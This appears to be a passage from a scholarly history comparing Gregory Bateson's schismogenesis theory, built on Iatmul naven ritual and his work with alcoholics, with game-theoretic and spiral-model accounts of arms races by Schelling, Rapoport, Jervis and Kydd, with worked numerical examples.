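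Bateson's doubt about transitivity is harder to answer. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. The reply that a payoff may include anything also weakens the theory, because any behaviour then maximises something, and the theory predicts nothing until someone has decided what the players want.

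Game theorists can also analyze games with no fixed end. In the arms game where a lead is worth 3, each state gets 0 from mutual restraint and −1 from mutual arming, while a state that arms alone gets 2. Two states play it every year, and after each year the chance that they will play again is p. Each refrains from arming until the other arms, and then arms for good. A state that breaks the peace gains 2 that year and loses 1 in every later year. The expected number of later years is p/(1 − p), so the state comes out ahead only if p/(1 − p) is less than 2, or p is below two-thirds. If p is 0.9, the state gains 2 and can expect to lose 9.

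If both rivals knew that a certain year would be the last, nothing would deter them from arming in it. Restraint the year before would then earn no reward, and the same reasoning would rule out restraint in every earlier year. The open future, which Bateson raised as an objection to the theory, therefore makes peace easier to explain. The theory can also account for his point about ruin, because a greater chance that one rival will collapse or withdraw lowers p, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

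But permanent arming is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever the value of p. The calculation shows that restraint is possible, but not which pattern two rivals will settle into. That depends on what each has come to expect of the other, and Bateson's theory is about how such expectations form.

A modeller can represent a change of rules by drawing up a larger game in which proposing a treaty is one of the moves. The economist Thomas Schelling was using game theory to argue for arms control well before Bateson's lecture. But someone still has to choose the rules of the larger game. Erickson, in *The World the Game Theorists Made*, notes that many critics still accuse game theory's proponents of a thin view of human choice.

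Bateson's most distinctive claim, that using game theory changes the people who use it, is an empirical one, so better mathematics cannot settle it. If he was right, officials who took advice based on the theory for years should have considered fewer ways of ending a rivalry than they did before, or than officials who never took it. One could look for this by counting how often government policy papers discussed proposals to change the terms of the contest, and tracing what became of them. Bateson did not attempt the comparison.

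## Why some rivalries stop: the second edition of Naven and the essay on alcoholism, 1958–1971

Bateson's argument with von Neumann did not resolve a problem in his own theory. If rivals drive each other to ever greater extremes, the Iatmul should have torn their villages apart long before he arrived. Part of his answer in 1936 was that symmetrical and complementary behaviour are in some sense opposites, so a people who practised both might balance one against the other. In a new epilogue to the second edition of *Naven* (1958), he called this answer unsatisfactory because it relied on two separate processes happening to be equally strong.

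### A restraint that grows with the rivalry

Suppose that the rivalry in a village stands at 100 points on some scale and grows by 10 per cent a year when unchecked. A restraint that removes 10 points a year will hold it at 100. But if a bad quarrel raises the rivalry to 110, it grows by 11 points the next year while the restraint still removes only 10, and after twenty years it reaches about 167. Now suppose that the restraint removes an extra 3 points for every 10 points of rivalry above 100. The rivalry then falls from 110 to 108 in the first year and to about 103 after five. Because the restraint now increases with the rivalry, the village can recover from the quarrel.

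The second arrangement is negative feedback. Bateson had come close to the idea in 1936, when he borrowed the term "dynamic equilibrium" from chemistry. In a chemical equilibrium two opposite reactions go on at once, and the speed of each depends on how much the other has produced. He could find no such link between the two kinds of schismogenesis, so he did not take the idea further.

He had also ruled out explaining a custom by its results. Saying that the Iatmul held ceremonies because these would keep the village together seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. Negative feedback removes this difficulty. The governor of a steam engine, for example, lets in less steam as the engine speeds up, which keeps the speed fairly steady even though no part of the engine aims at that result.

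Bateson first heard about feedback in 1942, at a conference of the Macy Foundation, an American medical charity, where Warren McCulloch and Julian Bigelow were discussing it excitedly. After the war he asked Frank Fremont-Smith of the foundation for a conference on the subject and learned that Fremont-Smith had just arranged one, with McCulloch as chairman. This was the first of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, which ran from 1946 to 1953. Engineers already knew about negative feedback, and physiologists had used it to explain how the body keeps its internal state steady. The conferences gave Bateson the idea that negative feedback might work in a society too.

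A correction that responds to the problem can still fail if it is too weak, too strong or too late, and Bateson stressed that the behaviour of a system with such corrections depends on timing. If the restraint in the village example takes away an extra 12 for every 10 of the previous year's excess, the rivalry goes from 110 to 111, 100, 87, 85, 100 and 117 in successive years, and the swings keep widening.

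### The uncle's answer to a boast

Bateson now asked whether anything in Iatmul life caused growing symmetrical rivalry to trigger complementary behaviour that would reduce it. He found the answer on page 8 of his own book. A young man could properly boast in front of his mother's brother, but if he overdid it, the uncle might move as if to turn his buttocks towards him, threatening the gesture that is the climax of the naven ceremony. The threat usually silenced the nephew. If it did not, people said, the uncle might complete the gesture, and the nephew would then owe him shell valuables.

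In 1936 Bateson treated this as an odd case, because the uncle acts out of annoyance, whereas in most naven he is congratulating his nephew. In 1958 he suggested that it was the primary case. A nephew who kills an enemy or makes a canoe has also gained status, which makes him something of a rival to his uncle.

The uncle responds to the boast by humbling himself so grotesquely that the nephew has nothing left to compete with, instead of outboasting the young man or putting him in his place. Since uncle and nephew normally belong to different clans, Bateson thought the custom might also protect the village. When two clans become fiercer rivals, their members will insult each other more often. Some of these quarrels will be between an uncle and his nephew, and will set off the ritual, which reaffirms a tie between the two clans.

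He had little direct evidence for this. None of the five naven he witnessed was a response to a boast. The one time he saw the full gesture, the nephew was dancing as an ancestor of his uncle's clan, which counted as a service to it. When he asked the Iatmul what naven was for, they listed achievements and mentioned boasting only as an afterthought. The rarity of the full gesture does not settle the question, because people seldom have to carry out a threat that works. On a later visit he learned that an uncle would threaten naven if his baby nephew urinated on his lap, but this is hardly a case of rivalry between clans. Bateson acknowledged that only statistics, which he did not have, could show whether rivalry between clans made naven more frequent and whether more naven made the village more stable.

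For the theory to work in both directions, too much complementary behaviour also had to set off rivalry. Bateson offered three examples:

- In the village of Tambunum, if two small boys did something that looked homosexual to their playmates, the others put sticks in their hands and made them fight.
- In the naven itself, the women who dressed in men's finery were claiming equality with the men at the same time as an uncle was abasing himself.
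- During initiation, the men bullied the novices into extreme submission while the two groups of initiators competed fiercely with each other.

In the first example, one kind of behaviour clearly provokes the other. The second and third examples show only that both kinds occur on the same occasion, which would also be true if custom simply prescribed both.

Bateson also thought the alternation mattered because of an idea from the psychology of learning. An animal in an experiment learns more than the task. If food follows a bell whatever a dog does, the dog learns to salivate at the bell, but it may also learn to act as if it could predict events and not influence them. Bateson called this second kind of learning "deutero-learning". Similarly, someone who has often faced a rival comes to expect rivalry, perhaps from everybody, and so behaves in a way that teaches others to expect it too.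 But the Iatmul grew up watching rivalry and ritual humility alternate, so he supposed that they learned to expect the change and to bring it about themselves.

The first half of this argument suggests how the response to a rival's weapons, which is constant in Richardson's equations, could grow stronger during a race, because each round of arming would teach officials to expect the next. The second half is less encouraging for rival states, whose officials may never have seen a rivalry end except in defeat.

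### How a village splits

Iatmul villages did split, and Bateson had described how in 1936. The Iatmul had no courts or officials, and no group seriously punished its own members. A young man in the village of Kankanamun once offended his whole initiation group by making love to his wife in its ceremonial house. The others harangued him far into the night but took none of his pigs, because he was one of them. If the offender belonged to a different group, the injured side took revenge or accepted compensation in shells, pigs or areca nuts. Relatives joined in on both sides, so a small quarrel could divide a large part of the village.

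Bateson saw one of these quarrels grow and stop in Palimbai. A man called Koulavwan came home from a trading trip and heard that a kinsman who shared his house had reached into Koulavwan's wife's mosquito bag in the night. He insulted the kinsman and beat his own wife for not telling him herself. In the middle of the next night he attacked the kinsman and beat his wife again, and the couple fell into the floodwater under the house. When she screamed, her father and another older kinsman came and made a show of beating Koulavwan with a paddle and a sago stalk. Koulavwan's father told them that the woman no longer belonged to them. The older men argued about the quality of the shells in the bride price, then about which of them deserved the credit for killing a man years before. Koulavwan then stepped between them and said that their fathers must not fight. His wife's kinsmen agreed that he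 had their blood through his mother. Both sides exchanged areca nuts and went back to bed.

Nobody performed a naven that night. The quarrel ended because the man at its centre was related to both sides, which fits Bateson's earlier account of the ceremony better than his later one. In 1936 he had argued that naven kept alive the ties that marriages create between clans. The Iatmul had no regular system for repeating a marriage between the same families in later generations, so without naven these ties would have faded, leaving fewer people with a reason to make peace. On this view, the ceremony helps to settle quarrels that arise years later. The 1958 epilogue treats it as an immediate response to rivalry, for which there is less evidence.

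When peacemaking failed, one group left and founded a village elsewhere. Villages always split between groups whose members were related through men, which broke the marriage ties between those groups, and people always blamed a quarrel. Since the larger villages were constantly close to splitting, Bateson concluded that they could not have grown so big without naven or something that served the same purpose.

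The new village kept the customs of the old one. Bateson contrasted this with Europe, where people who break away from a society usually do so because they reject some of its principles, and then start a community based on different ones. The Iatmul split over personal disputes. They had no central authority to rebel against and tended to think a strong man could break the rules, so those who left had no new doctrine. They set up the same rival groups and could in time quarrel and split again.

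Leaving therefore ended a particular quarrel without changing the habits that had produced it. Those who left also needed somewhere to go, and a state cannot move out of range of intercontinental missiles.

### The contest with the bottle

Bateson's other account of how a rivalry ends concerns a single person. For about two years between 1949 and 1952, he worked with a few alcoholic patients at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California. They had other diagnoses too, mostly schizophrenia, and he feared he had not helped them at all. Several belonged to Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship whose members help each other stay sober. His 1971 essay "The Cybernetics of 'Self'" draws on his work with these men and on AA's own writings.

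Bateson argued that the sober alcoholic suffers from a symmetrical kind of pride. The alcoholic takes no particular satisfaction in anything he has done, but he cannot refuse a challenge. When friends tell him to be strong, he sets out to prove that he can stay sober. If he succeeds for a while, he has nothing left to prove, and the challenge becomes to risk a single drink. He takes the drink and goes on a binge. In his 1942 essay on morale, Bateson had described the same symmetrical pattern, in which effort slackens once the opponent looks weak.

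The contest may start with friends who match each other drink for drink. Later the drinker's wife and friends call his drinking a weakness, and he resents them and insists on his strength. As he gets worse, his wife has to manage or protect him, and he is too proud to accept depending on her. In the end he is trying to show that the bottle cannot kill him.

The exchange between the drinker and his wife is schismogenesis in the full sense, because each responds to what the other does. Bateson allowed for a "real or fictitious" opponent, but the bottle does not respond, so the drinker's contest with it takes place within him, and whether it escalates depends on what he tells himself.

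Bateson thought that such a man usually changes only after he has "hit bottom", as AA members put it. He may lose his job or his wife, or suffer an attack of delirium. Bateson compared the panic of hitting bottom to that of a driver who presses what he knows is the brake and feels the car go faster. AA advised anyone unsure whether he was an alcoholic to go to the nearest bar, start drinking and try to stop abruptly. Hitting bottom makes change possible but does not guarantee it. If friends or doctors reassure the man too soon, he may recover his pride and go on to a worse disaster, and some drinkers die before they reach the bottom.

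AA's first two steps ask a member to admit that he is powerless over alcohol and to believe that a power greater than himself could restore him to sanity. Bateson saw this as ending the alcoholic's contest with himself, not as giving in to drink. The alcoholic had divided himself into a will and a craving that the will was supposed to control, and the will kept losing. When he admits that he is an alcoholic through and through, he is no longer divided. He can then see himself as part of something larger, such as the fellowship or God as he understands him. The relation of a part to a whole is complementary, but in AA it does not involve obeying a master. The power neither rewards nor punishes, and AA's central office cannot command the local groups.

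Bateson thought that getting drunk gives the alcoholic a similar but brief relief, because alcohol lets him feel part of a group instead of in competition with it. He admitted that direct evidence for this was scarce and relied on ritual, song and story. Even if AA members stayed sober longer than other drinkers, that would not confirm the theory, because the sober friends and regular meetings AA provides could also explain it. Bateson did not claim that every alcoholic was like this, that AA offered the only right way to live, or that all relations between people should be complementary.

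### Surrender between states

In the same essay Bateson wrote that an arms race slows down if the two nations accept some complementary element in their relationship, such as dominance, dependency or admiration, and speeds up if they reject it. For example, a government might rely on its rival for grain or openly admire its science while still matching its missiles.

He then described the danger of this remedy. If nation A sees the relationship as complementary, signs that B is weaker will encourage A to "go ahead with hopes of conquest" rather than relax. For this passage he cited Richardson and the first part of his own 1946 article on armaments, which suggests that he had already made the point to the atomic scientists.

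Animal behaviour illustrates the difference. A wolf that is losing a fight with another wolf may signal surrender, and the winner stops. Bateson explained this without supposing a special inhibition. The winner was fighting because the other wolf was fighting, and that stimulus has gone. But a lion does not stop attacking a zebra because the zebra is weak. A state considering disarmament needs to know whether its rival would stop, like the wolf, or attack, like the lion. The surest way to find out is to appear weak, which is dangerous if the rival would attack.

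Game theorists would give a similar warning, since visible restraint is safe in a stag hunt but invites exploitation in a prisoner's dilemma. In their games, only a change in the payoffs would change how a rival responds to restraint, whereas Bateson expected the response to depend on the habits that the two sides had taught each other. He also noted that people and animals can switch abruptly from one pattern to the other. For example, a bully may turn coward when challenged, and a retreating animal may turn and fight to the death. How a government responded to weakness ten years ago is therefore only a rough guide to how it will respond now.

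In both of Bateson's successful cases, the one who gives way is protected. An Iatmul uncle can safely humble himself because custom then obliges his nephew to pay him. The alcoholic yields to a fellowship that gains nothing by ruining him. Two hostile governments have neither protection. To create one, other countries would have to punish a state for exploiting its rival's restraint, perhaps by turning against it. Countries with ties to both rivals could also do what Koulavwan did in Palimbai. But the relatives who came running that night mostly took sides before anyone made peace, and allies tend to do the same.

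An alcoholic can also surrender without anyone else's agreement, but two rival states would both have to accept that they were parts of something larger. If only one did, it would become weaker. AA members can each understand the greater power in their own way, while governments that want to limit weapons have to agree on the same numbers and on who will check them. Bateson ended the essay without suggesting an institution for this. He listed "nation versus nation" and man against his environment among the results of a mistaken way of seeing the world, and doubted that a species with advanced technology could survive if it kept thinking like this. The threat of nuclear war gives two rivals a common interest that neither can secure alone. But game theory can represent that interest by making war the worst outcome for both, without any change in how the rivals see themselves.

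The village also has the advantage that its correction needs no planning. An uncle who threatens naven is annoyed with his nephew and need not think about the unity of the village. In an arms race the expense grows automatically with the weapons, but by Richardson's condition this is not enough to stop the race if each side responds strongly to the other. Any further restraint has to come from officials who decide to act against the habits they learned during the race. They may also act late, since they learn about the other side's weapons only after it has begun to build them.

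Governments, like drinkers, may change course when they are frightened enough. A crisis such as the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 may show leaders that they have less control than they thought. It may also persuade them that firmness works, which would leave them like an alcoholic whose friends have reassured him too soon. A drinker may survive several such failures and still recover, but if two governments misjudge a nuclear crisis, the resulting war may leave them no chance to learn from it.

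## What game theory and the spiral model say about arms races, 1950–1997

A nuclear crisis can be dangerous even if neither government wants a war, because each may fear that the other is about to strike. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared this to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot. Schelling asked whether such suspicion could feed on itself until two sensible people fired, which is close to asking whether schismogenesis can happen between rational players.

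### The fear of surprise attack

Schelling gave the game these payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

As in the stag hunt, neither side has a reason to attack if it is sure the other will hold back. Schelling then supposed that each side might attack against its own interest, through madness, miscalculation or accident, and that both sides knew how likely this was.

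Suppose each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking even when it intends to hold back. If both intend to hold back, there is a 64 per cent chance that neither attacks. The expected gains and losses from one-sided attacks cancel out, so each side can expect a payoff of 0.64. If A decides to attack, it gets 0.5 unless B attacks too, or 0.4 on average. Both sides therefore hold back. If the chance is 0.8 on each side, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, the threshold is 0.5. Both sides attack even if only one is above it, because the other attacks in self-defence and the unreliable side, expecting this, attacks as well.

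In Schelling's model, each side's fear does not add to the other's as he had expected. The chance of attack either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. When the risk is 0.2, it stays there, because each side can work out that the other has no good reason to strike, so the fear of being feared adds nothing.

Suspicion does build up if fear makes each man more likely to fire without his deciding anything. Suppose that each man's chance of firing is 10 per cent plus half of what he believes the other's chance to be. Each starts at 10 per cent, reacts to the other by rising to 15, then to 17.5, and they settle at 20. If each adds four-fifths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 50, and if each adds nine-tenths, both become certain to fire. Schelling wrote that a pair of linked differential equations would describe this process, and Richardson's model of an arms race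 has the same form. But Schelling thought the process was physiological, since a calm person decides whether to shoot and does not decide to become slightly more likely to shoot.

Schelling found two ways in which rational decisions could still produce a spiral. A government may decide by vote, and its members may differ in how much danger they need to see before voting to attack. If chance also affects who turns up, a majority for war becomes gradually more likely as the danger grows. Warning systems can have the same effect. A radar crew may mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and unless its equipment improves, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will order its crews to treat doubtful signals as bombers. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to do the same.

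Both governments end up less safe than if neither had adjusted its orders. They cannot easily agree to relax, because neither can check how much proof the other will require in an emergency. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system. He compared them to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

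In game theory, imperfect instruments are therefore enough to create a loop of mutual reaction, even without anger, pride or any change in what the players want. This loop raises the risk of war but does not explain why arsenals grow, and better radar could weaken it without improving relations between the rivals.

### Fights, games and debates

Schelling published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which Anatol Rapoport and the economist Kenneth Boulding helped to found at the University of Michigan in 1957. Both had read Richardson's unpublished work on microfilm that his son brought to a research centre in California. Schelling was never quite one of their group. Tomas Rangil (2006) reports in *The Making of a “Science of War and Peace”* that after a conference in 1959 Schelling told them he might not fully share their spirit, since he thought skilful military policy could serve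 peace.

Rapoport's *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) includes both approaches. It divides conflicts into three kinds and puts the arms race in a part called "The Blindness of the Mass". *Three Modes of Conflict* (Rapoport, 1961) explains that in a fight, the opponent is merely a noxious stimulus that each side wants to destroy or drive away. Each aggressive act stimulates another, and the process is mostly automatic. In a game, the players reason about each other's choices and try to outwit each other. In a debate, each tries to change how the other thinks.

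Richardson's equations describe fights, since he wrote that they show what people would do if they did not stop to think. Bateson's rivals are harder to classify. The two groups of Iatmul initiators were playing a game in some respects. Neither wanted to drive the other away, because it could not outdo an absent rival, and both knew the rules of their contest and could exploit them, as one group did by accusing the other of being afraid. But the taunt worked because the other group could not bear to let it pass, which is how people behave in a fight. Symmetrical schismogenesis seems to be a fight that people conduct through the moves of a game, and Rapoport's classification has no separate category for this.

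Rapoport held that debaters, before arguing for their own position, must state their opponent's position until the opponent agrees that they have put it fairly. They must also name the conditions under which the opponent would be right. For example, someone who calls white black is right about a photographic negative. Marshall Wood agreed with these principles in his *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), but complained that Rapoport had not followed them when commenting on Wood's own paper in the same issue. In *Three Modes of Conflict* (1978), a lecture given in Hiroshima, Rapoport no longer thought that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union was chiefly about ideology. Their leaders seemed to him more interested in a global game of strategy, which a debate would not have done much to end.

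### Three hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Rapoport and Albert Chammah ran experiments with such a game between 1962 and 1964, according to Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, and published them in the book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965). Pairs of students who could not talk to each other chose between cooperating and defecting 300 times in a row, for small amounts of money. In one version, each player gained 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected, while a player who defected alone gained 10 and his partner lost 10.

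On average, cooperation fell at first and then recovered, but by the end most pairs were either cooperating nearly every time or defecting nearly every time. More than half of the pairs of men had settled into cooperation, according to a 1970 review in The New York Review of Books. Pairs of women cooperated less, for reasons the reviewer thought unclear. When researchers in Britain repeated the 300 rounds by computer many years later, they found the same difference between men and women but no early decline in cooperation.

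The members of a pair also came to cooperate about equally often, so one could predict a player's behaviour much better from his partner's than from anything about him at the start. The usual explanation was that players imitate each other. O'Grady (1970), in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, proposed instead that they respond to the meaning they find in each other's choices, which is closer to what Bateson had argued about gifts in *Naven*.

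These results are the best experimental evidence in this period for one part of Bateson's theory. Pairs with the same instructions and payoffs came to treat each other in opposite ways because of what had happened between them. But players who answered like with like often became steadily friendlier, so answering in kind is not enough to cause escalation. Bateson recognised this when he described people whose reactions make them fonder of each other. The game also had only two moves, so nobody could answer a defection with a bigger one, which an experiment on schismogenesis would have to allow.

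Some players went on cooperating while their partners kept defecting. The reviewer called these "martyr" runs and reported that they failed to win the partner's cooperation about two and a half times as often as they succeeded. This result is discouraging for a state that hopes to end an arms race by setting an example, though the students lost only a few cents and could afford to keep trying.

Game theory explains the two patterns fairly well, because in a repeated prisoner's dilemma both restraint and permanent defection can be equilibria. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette later tested this in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* with people who each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. When the chance of further rounds was too low to support cooperation, it fell with experience until it was about as rare as in a game played once. The payoffs thus limited how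 much people could learn to cooperate, whatever habits they brought to the game.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis compared two explanations of international conflict that lead to opposite advice. The spiral model begins with the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for safety threatens its neighbours, and adds a misperception. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that their rivals know it too, so when a rival arms, they attribute it to ambition rather than fear. They arm in response, and the rival, reasoning the same way, takes this as proof of their ambition. In this model, firmness makes the conflict worse, and the remedy is to reassure the other side.

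The deterrence model assumes a state that really wants to expand. Such a state tests its opponents, often over something minor, and takes a concession as a sign that it can safely demand more. Britain and France gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, and he invaded Poland the next year. In this model, conciliation makes things worse, so opponents should show firmness early, even over interests that matter little in themselves.

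Jervis thought each model fit a different kind of opponent. People who disagreed about policy towards the Soviet Union mostly disagreed about what the Soviet leaders wanted. Leaders usually have to choose a policy before they know which kind of opponent they face.

The contrast resembles the one in Bateson's 1942 essay on morale, between symmetrical rivals, who are provoked by strength, and complementary rivals, who are encouraged by weakness. In Jervis's account, states respond to strength out of fear and to weakness out of ambition, whereas Bateson thought that people respond as they have learned to, and that the same person may switch from one pattern to the other. If he was right, knowing an opponent's intentions would not be enough to choose a policy, because the policy might change how the opponent responds.

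In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Jervis asked when the dilemma is mild and when it is severe. He thought that this depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell weapons for defence from weapons for attack:

| | States cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones | States can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | Severe: each state's safety threatens the others, and there is a reason to strike first | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may still pay |
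| **Defence has the advantage** | Milder: arms still cause alarm, but a state can usually afford to be safe | Mildest: a state can protect itself without alarming anyone |

He proposed measuring the advantage roughly by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each additional dollar its neighbour spends on forces that could attack.

This gives a reason for the strength of the response in Richardson's equations. Suppose one state spends an extra 100 and its neighbour can offset this with 60. If the first state cannot tell whether the neighbour's new forces are defensive, it offsets them with 36, the neighbour responds with about 22, and their combined extra spending approaches 250. If it can see that the neighbour has built only fortifications, it has no need to respond, and the total stops at 160. If offsetting 100 takes 120, the responses grow without limit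 unless one side can show that its forces are defensive. The rivals may be equally suspicious in all three cases. Leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the truth. The generals of 1914 believed that attack had the advantage until trench warfare showed otherwise.

### Kydd's rational spiral

Jervis's spiral depends on leaders misjudging how others see them. In "Game Theory and the Spiral Model" (1997), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd examined whether states could fall into a spiral without this mistake. In his model, neither state knows whether the other is greedy or only wants to be safe, or how much the other fears it. Each state updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

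A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. States A and B both want only safety, and they are playing a stag hunt. Each should refrain from arming if it thinks the chance that the other is arming is below one in three. A greedy state always arms, and a peaceful state arms only if it is afraid. A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is greedy and, if B is peaceful, a 20 per cent chance that it is afraid. A therefore puts the chance that B is arming at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 per cent, and refrains.

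But B has received an alarming report and now believes there is a 40 per cent chance that A is greedy, so B arms. A then revises its estimate. Greed accounted for 10 of the 28 percentage points, so the chance that B is greedy becomes 10/28, or about 36 per cent. This is more than one in three, so A arms as well, even if it assumes that only a greedy B would go on arming. Two peaceful states are now arming against each other, and neither has made an error in reasoning.

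B's next step depends on how it interprets A's reply:

| What B believes about A | B's estimate that A is greedy, after A arms |
|---|---|
| A peaceful A would certainly have answered B's arms | 40 per cent, as before |
| A peaceful A would have answered half the time | 57 per cent |
| A peaceful A would have had no reason to answer | 100 per cent |

In the last row, B makes the mistake Jervis described. In the top row, B understands that it provoked the reply and learns nothing from it, so its suspicion stops growing even though both sides are armed.

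Rational suspicion also has no built-in tendency to rise. Before B acted, A faced a 28 per cent chance that its estimate would rise to 36 per cent and a 72 per cent chance that it would fall to zero, because a greedy B would certainly have armed. The weighted average is 10 per cent, the same as A's starting estimate. Two peaceful states can therefore fall into a spiral through bad luck, but their suspicion should fall more often than it rises. Kydd concluded in a later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), that when rational states end up in conflict, at least one of them probably wanted more than safety.

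Historians could check whether governments reason as Kydd's states do. A government that does should be much less alarmed by weapons it knows it provoked than by unprovoked ones. In Bateson's theory, as in Schelling's example of the nervous householder, a reply is a stimulus whatever it reveals, so both kinds of weapons should make a government equally hostile. But a government that reacted this way could also be making Jervis's mistake, so this comparison alone would not distinguish Bateson's theory from the spiral model.

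### Do the rivals' aims change?

Bateson's claim that a contest changes what the rivals want separates him more clearly from both Jervis and Kydd, whose peaceful states want safety throughout and change only their beliefs. One can look for the difference by asking what would make both sides stop. Reassurance is enough in a stag hunt, and a treaty that reliably binds both sides is enough in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that arming has become worth an extra 2 to each government because of the jobs, careers and pride that depend on it. Mutual arming then has a payoff of 1 instead of −1, which is more than the 0 from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this game deadlock, and in it neither government would gain from a treaty, even one with perfect inspection.

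If two rivals began in a stag hunt and ended in deadlock, and no new danger or outside interest explained the change, Bateson's theory would have strong support. Records of what each government would have accepted at different times could show such a change.

Game theorists can also let preferences change if they supply a rule for the change. In some models, certain preferences spread because the people who hold them do well. During an arms race, a government may promote the officials who favour more weapons, and its aims would then harden even if no official changed his mind. Bateson, by contrast, expected people to learn new aims from the contest. A historian could compare these explanations by following the same officials over the years to see whether they changed their minds or were replaced.

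Players in laboratory games cooperate less when experimenters encourage them to think competitively, so a setting can change what people try to achieve. This evidence is limited because Bateson's theory requires the contest itself to make people competitive. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that game theory also missed a conflict inside each competitor, who may regret harming a rival even while doing so. A modeller can include regret by subtracting something from a player's payoff for the other side's losses, but this leaves open whether a long rivalry reduces the regret. Bateson's theory adds most on this question, because game theory and the spiral model can accommodate a change of aims but do not predict one.

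### Does rank matter more than gain?

In symmetrical schismogenesis each side measures itself against the other. A boast succeeds only if it is bigger than the last one, and if two villages both grew more yams, that would not settle which had won. Schelling used "winning" to mean gaining by one's own values, not relative to the adversary. But game theory can also include players who value rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prisoner's dilemma does not depend on selfishness or on any particular aim. Players who rationally pursue any goals may end up further from them than if they had not pursued them rationally.

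The political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote one such payoff in 1988. A state that gains V from an agreement, while its partner gains W, values the agreement at

U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose that an agreement would give A 3 and B 5. If k is 0, A values it at 3 and accepts. If k is 2, A values it at −1 and refuses, although it would have gained.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that states need not care about rank for its own sake to behave like this. If B could use its extra 2 to build an army and attack with few losses, A has good reason to refuse the agreement out of concern for its future. If B would lose more in a war than it could gain, A no longer has that reason. This suggests a way to tell the two views apart. A state that cares about rank only because of the danger should stop caring when a lead no longer has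 any military use, but a rival of Bateson's kind should keep caring.

In the version of the Michigan experiment described earlier, players who cared only about beating their partner should never have cooperated. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave the partners level, while defecting alone puts a player 20 ahead. Since more than half of the pairs of men settled into cooperation, many of those men must have cared more about money than about beating their partner. But they could not talk to their partners and had no audience, whereas Iatmul men boasted in front of their whole village.

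The reviewer also remarked that people keep playing games even when they lose more often than they win, and that most of us get little pleasure from beating a beginner. Someone who wanted only the prize would choose the weakest opponent available. Bateson's account fits if states seek out near-equal rivals and lose interest in weak ones, but a state that wants only safety would also watch its strongest neighbour most closely. The pursuit of rank therefore gives Bateson's theory a clear advantage over the others only where a lead brings no safety or material gain, as in boasting. In an arms race, game theory can usually explain the same behaviour.

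### Does an unlike relationship help?

Bateson thought that a little complementary behaviour steadies a symmetrical rivalry. Game theorists reach a similar conclusion by linking issues, so that a state that cheats on one agreement loses the benefit of another. In the arms game described earlier, which two states play every year, a state that breaks the peace gains 2 and then loses 1 in every later year. It does at least as well by keeping the peace if the chance p of another year is at least two-thirds. If trade also brings each state 1 a year and stops for good the year after either of them arms, a state that breaks the peace loses 2 in every later year, and the threshold for p falls to one-half. With p at 0.6, two states that would otherwise have armed can keep the peace.

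This calculation depends only on the value of the trade, so the states might sell each other machines, or one might send grain and the other oil. The trade also has to be valuable to both sides. If A gains from it and B does not, B still needs a p of two-thirds, and the trade does nothing to hold B back.

Bateson's theory differs on both points. He expected the form of the relationship to matter, so one village cricket match a year could have an effect out of all proportion to its value. He also thought unlike relationships such as dominance and admiration could slow a race, and these need not bring both sides equal material benefits. A fair test would compare rivals with like links to rivals with unlike links of similar value, and see which escalated less. Apparently nobody had done this by 1997, and it would be hard because every pair of rivals differs in many other ways. Bateson's prediction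 is distinctive, but he supported it mostly with examples he already knew. It would be easier to start in the laboratory, where an experimenter could pay two players the same amount for exchanging like or unlike tasks between rounds of a contest.

### Could anything refute schismogenesis?

A critic could object that these comparisons give Bateson's theory more precision than it has. He offered no units for measuring a rivalry. If a rivalry escalates, the theory explains it, and if it does not, one of the restraining factors must have been at work. Bateson listed five of these factors in 1935 and eight in 1936, and mutual dependence could both restrain rivals and hold them together long enough to escalate. The theory is even more flexible about weakness, because it fits any response if the label is chosen afterwards. If a state relaxes when its rival weakens, the relationship was symmetrical,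 and if it attacks, the relationship was complementary.

The objection validly applies to much of what Bateson wrote, and also to careless uses of game theory. An analyst who sees two states arming can call the situation a prisoner's dilemma and then cite the arming as evidence for the payoffs, or can choose between the spiral and deterrence models after seeing how a crisis ended. Schelling admitted that his assumption of rational behaviour might lead to a good approximation or to a caricature. Rapoport, whom the reviewer quotes, thought game theory had severe limitations as a guide to decisions in a conflict and valued it mainly as a source of insight.

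Game theory is, however, more rigorous than Bateson's theory. Once someone has written down the payoffs, anyone can work out what should follow and show if it did not. Schelling began with the intuition that fear compounds itself, but his calculation showed that it does not do so between clear-headed players with reliable information. Bateson never checked his formula for rivalry in this way, and the formula would have failed.

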